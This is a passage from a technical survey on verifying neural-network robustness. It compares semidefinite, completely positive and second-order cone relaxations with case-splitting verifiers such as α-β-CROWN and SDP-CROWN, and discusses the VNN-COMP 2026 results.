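Yang and colleagues report an average speedup of 4.5 times for boxes. But on the images it certified, the relaxation was faster than the solver only for the largest box in the table for each network. For the first network at 1.50, the relaxation took an average of 27 seconds on these images, and the solver took 192. At 1.75, the relaxation certified two images in about 40 seconds each, and the solver reached its time limit on both.

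The perturbations are very small. A value of 0.50 is half a grey level on the usual 0 to 255 scale, about a fiftieth of the ε = 0.1 used for the ReLU networks in earlier sections. A box of that size contains no 8-bit image besides the original, so the result matters only if the inputs can vary continuously.

### Euclidean perturbations and larger networks

The relaxation performs better relative to the solver when the input set is a Euclidean ball. The ball adds one quadratic constraint, which can be included in the semidefinite program like any other but makes the solver's linear problem nonlinear. In the next table, the radius is 255 times the Euclidean distance after scaling each pixel to [−1, 1].

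| Network | Radius | Certified, tightened relaxation | Certified, solver | Mean time, relaxation | Mean time, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 93 | 5.2 s | 33 s |
| 1 | 20 | 36 | 30 | 20 s | 447 s |
| 1 | 30 | 13 | 6 | 34 s | 556 s |
| 2 | 5 | 81 | 96 | 8.6 s | 3.3 s |
| 2 | 10 | 46 | 58 | 19 s | 273 s |
| 2 | 15 | 27 | 23 | 63 s | 476 s |

For the largest balls, the relaxation certified more images than the solver could within 600 seconds. The average speedup was 11.4.

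Experiments on random networks compared the bounds directly. The verifier minimises, so a higher bound is better. On 11 densely connected networks, the plain first-order bound was worse than the linear one in eight cases, which confirms that the situation described by the first theorem is common. For a network with 500 inputs and four layers of 100 neurons, the linear program gave a bound of −77.3, the plain relaxation −77.6 and the tightened relaxation −16.2. The tightened relaxation was also faster than the plain one, taking 1,341 seconds rather than 1,499. On 15 networks with at most ten nonzero weights per neuron, the plain relaxation always gave better bounds than the linear program, and tightening usually improved them much less than on the dense networks.

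Yang and colleagues also tested a network with hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 neurons on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The network classified only 48% of the test images correctly, including 22 of the first 40. The relaxation certified four of these 22 in 6 to 20 minutes each. With a limit of one hour, the solver certified only one of the four but found counterexamples for 12 other images. The two methods complement each other here, because a relaxation cannot prove that an image is not robust.

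Redundant constraints can speed up the exact solver too. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, work through a binary network one layer at a time. They solve small problems to find neurons whose output cannot change and pairs of neurons that cannot, for example, both be active. They add each finding to the full problem as a linear inequality. They also combine all wrong classes into a single problem.

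Their tests limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so they are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues. On a network with four hidden layers, the inequalities reduced the geometric mean solution time from 1,184 to 68 seconds and the number of timeouts from 11 to 1 out of 25. The average perturbation that the solver could verify within an hour rose from 2.17 to 3.88.

### Completely positive matrices

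For ReLU networks, products of bounds arise from an exact formulation. In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) describe each neuron with input v by two non-negative numbers, its output z and λ = z − v. The ReLU then becomes the equation zλ = 0. They split each network input into a positive and a negative part in the same way. Each inequality of the input set becomes an equation with a non-negative slack variable, so x ≤ 1 becomes x + s = 1. All variables are now non-negative, and all constraints are linear except the equations zλ = 0.

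As in the first-order relaxation, the unknown is a matrix of averages of products. But Brown and colleagues require it to be completely positive, which means that it is a sum of products ppᵀ of vectors p without negative entries. Dividing each vector by its entry for the constant 1 turns the matrix into a weighted average over points with non-negative coordinates. (Vectors in which this entry is zero do not matter, because they cannot affect the objective.) The optimum of this program equals the true optimum for three reasons:

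1. For every linear equation h = 0, the program requires both L(h) = 0 and L(h²) = 0. A square with average zero must be zero at every point, so each point satisfies the equation.
2. At every point zλ is non-negative. Since its average is zero, it is zero at every point, and each point satisfies the ReLU equation.
3. Each point is therefore a real computation of the network on a permitted input, and no average over such points can be better than the best one.

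*Globally Solving Concave Quadratic Programs via Doubly Nonnegative Relaxation* (2023) restates a general theorem of this kind, which rewrites a quadratic program as a linear program over completely positive matrices.

The second step fails for the ordinary first-order relaxation, because its points can have negative coordinates. In the first-order solution of the running example, λ for the first neuron is −0.293 at one of the two points and 0.707 at the other, so the ReLU equation holds only on average.

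The exact formulation is convex but intractable, since even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The simplest relaxation requires the matrix to be doubly non-negative, meaning positive semidefinite with no negative entries. This condition is equivalent to complete positivity for matrices with at most four rows, but weaker for larger ones. Parrilo's sum-of-squares methods give a sequence of tighter conditions that approach complete positivity but require increasing computation.

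A non-negative entry means that the product of two non-negative variables has a non-negative average, so these constraints are again redundant products. In the running example, let λ₁ and λ₂ be the values of λ for the two neurons. The first-order solution gives λ₁λ₂ an average of −0.207, so requiring a non-negative average excludes that solution. It is the only optimal solution, so this one inequality lowers the bound below 1 + √2.

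Brown and colleagues also show that further products of linear inequalities add nothing if every inequality has a slack variable and the program imposes L(h) = 0 and L(h²) = 0 for each resulting equation h = 0. The product of two inequalities is then the product of two slack variables, which is already constrained to be non-negative in the matrix. Several earlier relaxations multiply interval bounds on neurons with one another, which is redundant under these conditions.

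The tests used 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons. The doubly non-negative relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact, whereas the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues was never exact. Without the constraint that matrix entries be non-negative, the relative error was between 243 and 51,000. The constraint matters less for other methods than this range suggests, because the reduced program had no interval bounds on the neurons, and existing relaxations with such bounds had much smaller errors.

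Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (*(DNN)²*, 2026) confirmed the accuracy of the doubly non-negative relaxation on more small random networks, where it was exact in all but two cases. To solve it faster, they write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The resulting problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum whose value is not a valid bound. To rule this out, they search for dual multipliers that prove global optimality. The method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. The proof step still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, which cancels most of the speedup for now. It is not yet known whether the relaxation stays this accurate for large trained networks.

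### Keeping only selected products

A doubly non-negative matrix contains every pairwise product, which is too many for an image classifier. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, start from the triangle relaxation and add only a few products. Suppose they retain the product of an input x between l and u and a neuron output z between 0 and t. A new variable η stands for xz, and two others, ξ and ζ, stand for x² and z². The program then includes these conditions:

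- Four linear inequalities, called the McCormick envelope, each the product of a bound on x and a bound on z. For example, (x − l)z ≥ 0 becomes η ≥ lz.
- The conditions ξ ≥ x², ζ ≥ z² and η² ≤ ξζ. The last one makes a 2 × 2 block of the lifted matrix positive semidefinite.
- The ReLU equation z² = zv, which involves the products of z with all its inputs. The program writes out the retained products and replaces the sum of the others by a single variable with interval bounds.

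The quadratic conditions are second-order cone constraints, which require the length of a vector of linear expressions to be at most the value of another linear expression. They take much less computation than a positive semidefinite condition on the whole matrix. The standard setting keeps at most 32 products per hidden layer: 16 between adjacent layers, 8 within the layer and 8 within the previous layer. The selection favours variables that have wide intervals and strongly influence the margin.

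If all three methods use the same interval bounds and linear constraints, the new bound lies between the linear and semidefinite bounds, and retaining more products never makes it worse. This ordering is not guaranteed for the standard first-order relaxation, which lacks the triangle and McCormick inequalities.

Maleki and colleagues reported the following results for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons at ε = 0.1.

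| Method | Images certified | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 12.31% | – |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 52.31% | 0.31 min |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 86.15% | 329 min |
| Linear, then cone, then semidefinite | 86.15% | 71 min |

An attack failed on 90% of the images. The semidefinite program was unusually slow here. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues needed only about 25 minutes per image.

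It is unclear how much of the improvement over the linear relaxation comes from the retained products. At any point of the triangle relaxation, setting each new variable to the actual product or square satisfies the McCormick inequalities and the 2 × 2 conditions, so only the ReLU equation can exclude the point. That equation uses an interval for the omitted products, which is wide if the method omits nearly all of them. This network has 392,000 products of a pixel and a neuron, and the standard setting retains at most 16.

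Some of the improvement may instead come from the linear baseline, which is a separate implementation and may not reach the optimum of the triangle relaxation. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the baseline certified no images even at ε = 0.01, while the cone relaxation certified 86.67%. Solving the triangle relaxation alone with the same solver and interval bounds would isolate the effect of the products, but Maleki and colleagues report no such test.

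They also compared their method with α-β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained for certified robustness. In the runs both methods completed, the shares of images they certified differed by less than three percentage points, and the cone relaxation usually certified more. The cone relaxation took 43 seconds per image on MNIST and 305 on CIFAR-10, compared with 40 and 120 for α-β-CROWN. In two further settings, α-β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card, while the cone relaxation finished and certified 7% to 8% of the images.

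The last row of the table is for a verifier that, for each wrong class, tries the linear relaxation first, then the cone relaxation, and solves the semidefinite program only if both fail. It stops as soon as all three fail for one class. It certified as many images as the semidefinite relaxation alone in about a fifth of the time, and a faster version of the semidefinite step reduced the average time further, to 45 minutes.

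## Higher orders compared with case splitting and faster bounds

The tightened relaxations in the previous section stay at order one and leave some true properties unproved. To prove these properties, we can either raise the relaxation order or keep a bound that is fast to compute and split undecided neurons into their active and inactive cases. The leading verifiers use splitting.

### Splitting the running example

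The running example is f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1. Fixing the branch of each neuron gives four cases, and f is linear in each.

| Active neurons | f | Maximum | Gradient | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Second only | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

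Each maximum is found by solving a linear program in two variables, and the largest of these is the true maximum, 2. The last column also gives the Lipschitz constant for the sup norm, again 2, without any optimisation.

A verifier often needs fewer cases because branch and bound first computes a bound for the whole input set and splits a neuron only where that bound is too loose. For example, if we want to prove f < 2.2, the upper edges of the two triangles give only f ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, so we split the first neuron.

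- If it is inactive, f ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, and this case is finished.
- If it is active, f ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3, so we also split the second neuron. This gives f = 2x₁ ≤ 2 or f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The proof uses five bounds. Each is the maximum of a linear function over a box, and we can read that maximum off from the coefficients. The order-two certificate for the Lipschitz constant proves the same result with a single identity, but finding it requires solving a semidefinite program with an 11 × 11 matrix and 15 unknown moments.

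### How the work grows

With k undecided neurons, splitting produces at most 2ᵏ final cases. The order at which binary variables guarantee exactness requires a matrix with at least 2ᵏ rows. A verifier can process the cases one at a time or in parallel, but a semidefinite solver must handle the whole matrix at once. For a network with 784 inputs and 10 undecided neurons, splitting takes at most 1,024 small linear programs and is exact. The order-two matrix for the same network has 316,410 rows, and its bound may still not be exact.

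Splitting can also take far more computation than order two. Suppose a network adds up m copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 2m, and we want to prove f < 2m + ½. A copy contributes 3 to the bound instead of 2 until we split one of its neurons. After the split, it can still contribute 2 in either case. The verifier therefore has to split every copy in every case, which gives at least 2ᵐ final cases, or more than a million for m = 20. The order-two Lipschitz certificate is a sum of m separate certificates, so for m = 20 it needs only 20 matrices with 11 rows each. A verifier that bounded the independent parts separately would also avoid the exponential growth, and fully connected networks do not separate in this way.

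A tighter bound can also be used inside the splitting procedure. If it lets every branch stop ten splits earlier, it cuts the number of cases by a factor of about 1,000, so it saves time if it takes less than about 1,000 times longer to compute than the looser one. Yang and colleagues argue that semidefinite bounds could speed up exact solvers for binary networks in this way, especially for larger networks and perturbations, but their experiments run the two methods separately.

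### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common benchmarks and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. α-β-CROWN came first, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. vibecheck came second and PyRAT third. None of the tool descriptions mentions a semidefinite relaxation.

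α-β-CROWN replaces each undecided ReLU by an upper and a lower line and propagates these linear bounds through the network on a graphics card. The "α" stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which it adjusts by gradient steps to tighten the result. The "β" stands for multipliers that bring in the conditions v ≥ 0 or v ≤ 0 from earlier splits. It can also add cutting planes, which are further linear inequalities, and it uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

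The table shows its results on six benchmarks. Where a benchmark's limits vary or the report does not state a limit, the table gives the benchmark's total time divided by its number of properties.

| Benchmark | Network size | Property | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | Correct turn advisories | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Quadrotor controller | 6 inputs | Stability | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
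| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | Robustness | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | Robustness | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained for certification | 7-layer convolutional | Robustness | 360 s | 38 of 60 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million parameters | Robustness | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which can leave few neurons undecided.

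The entry SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then applies the same kind of linear bounds without splitting. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α-β-CROWN proved all of them, many in about two seconds. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, but using one would not tighten its bounds.

Case splitting also leaves some problems unsolved. The proposer of the certified-training benchmark ran α-β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for six networks. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5%), and on 14% of the tasks for the hardest network. The competition benchmark deliberately includes a larger share of these hard cases, so 38 out of 60 is not a typical success rate.

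### SDP-CROWN

Linear bound propagation works well when the input set is a box, but it can be very loose for a Euclidean ball. To bound each neuron, it encloses the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by keeping the slopes found by bound propagation but computing a better constant term directly from the ball.

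Let x be the vector of inputs to a layer of ReLUs, and suppose it lies within distance ρ of a centre x̂. For any output weights c, any slopes g and any λ > 0,

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ½[λ(ρ² − |x̂|²) + |φ|²/λ],

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0). Chiu and colleagues derive this from a first-order semidefinite relaxation, but we can also check it directly. We add ½λ(|x − x̂|² − ρ²), which is never positive on the ball, to c·ReLU(x) − g·x. The result is a sum of functions of one variable each, and minimising them separately gives the formula. The verifier therefore never solves a semidefinite program and only has to choose one extra number, λ, for each layer.

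The running example shows the effect when the input set is the unit disc. The two ReLU inputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then lie in a disc of radius √2. Ordinary bound propagation treats them as independent and gives f ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.414. The new formula gives an upper bound when we apply it to −f with slopes of −½. The best λ is ½, which gives f ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, the exact maximum. For the original square, enclosing the ReLU inputs in a disc of radius 2 gives f ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.414, the same as the first-order semidefinite bound and better than the linear bound of 3.

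Chiu and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the new constant term is the best possible for the given slopes. It can be smaller in magnitude than the ordinary one by a factor of up to √n. For deeper networks and other centres, the evidence is experimental. For three of their nine networks, the table gives the percentage of 200 test images certified and the average time per image. GCP-CROWN combines splitting with cutting planes. The first column counts images that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack failed.

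| Network and radius | Attack failed | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Product of layer constants | First-order semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% | 53% (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 77.5% | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% | too slow |

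The CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The comparison favours methods related to Lipschitz bounds, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants. Even the simple bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certifies far more images than GCP-CROWN on both convolutional networks. On the small fully connected network, case splitting and the full semidefinite relaxation both certify more images than SDP-CROWN. The experiments do not combine SDP-CROWN with case splitting, which might improve its results further.

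### Second-order relaxations at their largest

The next table compares these results with the largest second-order runs for which earlier sections give both a bound and a time.

| Method | Network | Quantity bounded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order two within cliques | 12 layers of 5 tanh neurons | Set of possible outputs | 462 s |
| Partial order two | 784 inputs, 500 ReLUs | Lipschitz constant of one class score | 12,246 s |
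| SDP-CROWN | About 65,000 neurons | Margins on a Euclidean ball | 73 s per image |
| α-β-CROWN | 138 million parameters | Margins under pixel changes | 1,200 s allowed per property, on average |

The times are not directly comparable. Those in the first row, from Newton and Papachristodoulou, were measured on a four-core computer, and those in the last two rows on machines with graphics cards. The input sets also differ, a single Lipschitz constant can serve many images, and the first network has random weights. But hardware alone cannot explain a difference of three orders of magnitude in the number of neurons, because the memory for order two grows with the fourth power of the clique size.

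Order two can be practical for problems with thousands of variables if the cliques are small. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* reports a maximum-cut problem with 5,005 variables, where applying order two to the cliques lowered the upper bound from 4,584, given by Shor's relaxation, to 4,003 in 374 seconds. The largest clique had 13 variables, fewer than the 14 neurons in two adjacent layers of seven.

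### Where higher orders could be useful

Small controllers are the most natural application, because they have few inputs and a failure can be dangerous. Newton and Papachristodoulou's tanh experiment gives some support, since order two gave tighter bounds than α-β-CROWN, although it took more than twice as long. However, many small controllers are still too wide. ACAS Xu has 50 neurons per layer, so one pair of adjacent layers would need about 169 terabytes for its block of the Newton matrix. The quadrotor benchmark is a better candidate. Ladner and colleagues list it with only 275 parameters, so order two might fit in memory, and all but two tools settled at most nine of its 80 properties. But order two would have to compete with those two, α-β-CROWN and vibecheck, which settled all 80 within the time limit.

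The evidence for semidefinite methods on Euclidean input sets is strong, and includes SDP-CROWN's results and the results for binary networks in the previous section. These results all use first-order bounds, though, so they do not show that a higher order would be worth the extra computation.

Polynomial specifications, such as a limit on the energy of a system, fit directly into the hierarchy as objectives or constraints. Linear bound propagation must enclose each nonlinear term, which can loosen the result, but the leading tools have still verified such properties. One benchmark checks predicted operating points of a power grid against constraints with quadratic and trigonometric terms, and α-β-CROWN settled 68 of its 69 properties. It also settled all 50 properties of a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark. Neither the competition nor the second-order experiments above include a comparison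 with order two on the same polynomial specifications, so they don't show whether the hierarchy has an advantage.

The argument from independent checking has better support, because anyone can check a sum-of-squares certificate without trusting the solver. The competition has no comparable check for proofs, and its organisers count a "property holds" answer as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT answered that all 200 properties hold, while α-β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so we cannot tell from the results whether the other 77 answers are correct. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools, including α-β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

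Splitting can produce checkable proofs too. In the running example, the list of cases and the linear bound for each form a complete proof. Such a proof grows with the number of cases, whereas the size of a second-order certificate depends only on the relaxation. Second-order certificates can need a correction for numerical errors, like the one Azuma and colleagues computed for a pair of neurons. Both kinds of proof usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

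### Width, memory and repeated solves

The strongest argument against higher orders is that trained networks are wide. As shown in earlier sections, using cliques and term sparsity does not eliminate the heavy computation that wide, fully connected layers require, and better solvers have not yet made order two practical for bounding a trained image classifier's margins.

The number of semidefinite programs adds to the difficulty. Newton and Papachristodoulou solve one for each face of the region that encloses the outputs. To certify an image, the standard formulation needs one for each wrong class. With 100 classes, the competition's limit of 100 seconds per image would leave about one second for each program. The cascade of Maleki and colleagues avoids many of these programs, but it still needs them for the classes that faster bounds leave undecided, which are the ones that would need a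 higher order. Bound propagation also has to consider every class, but it can process many classes and cases together on a graphics card.
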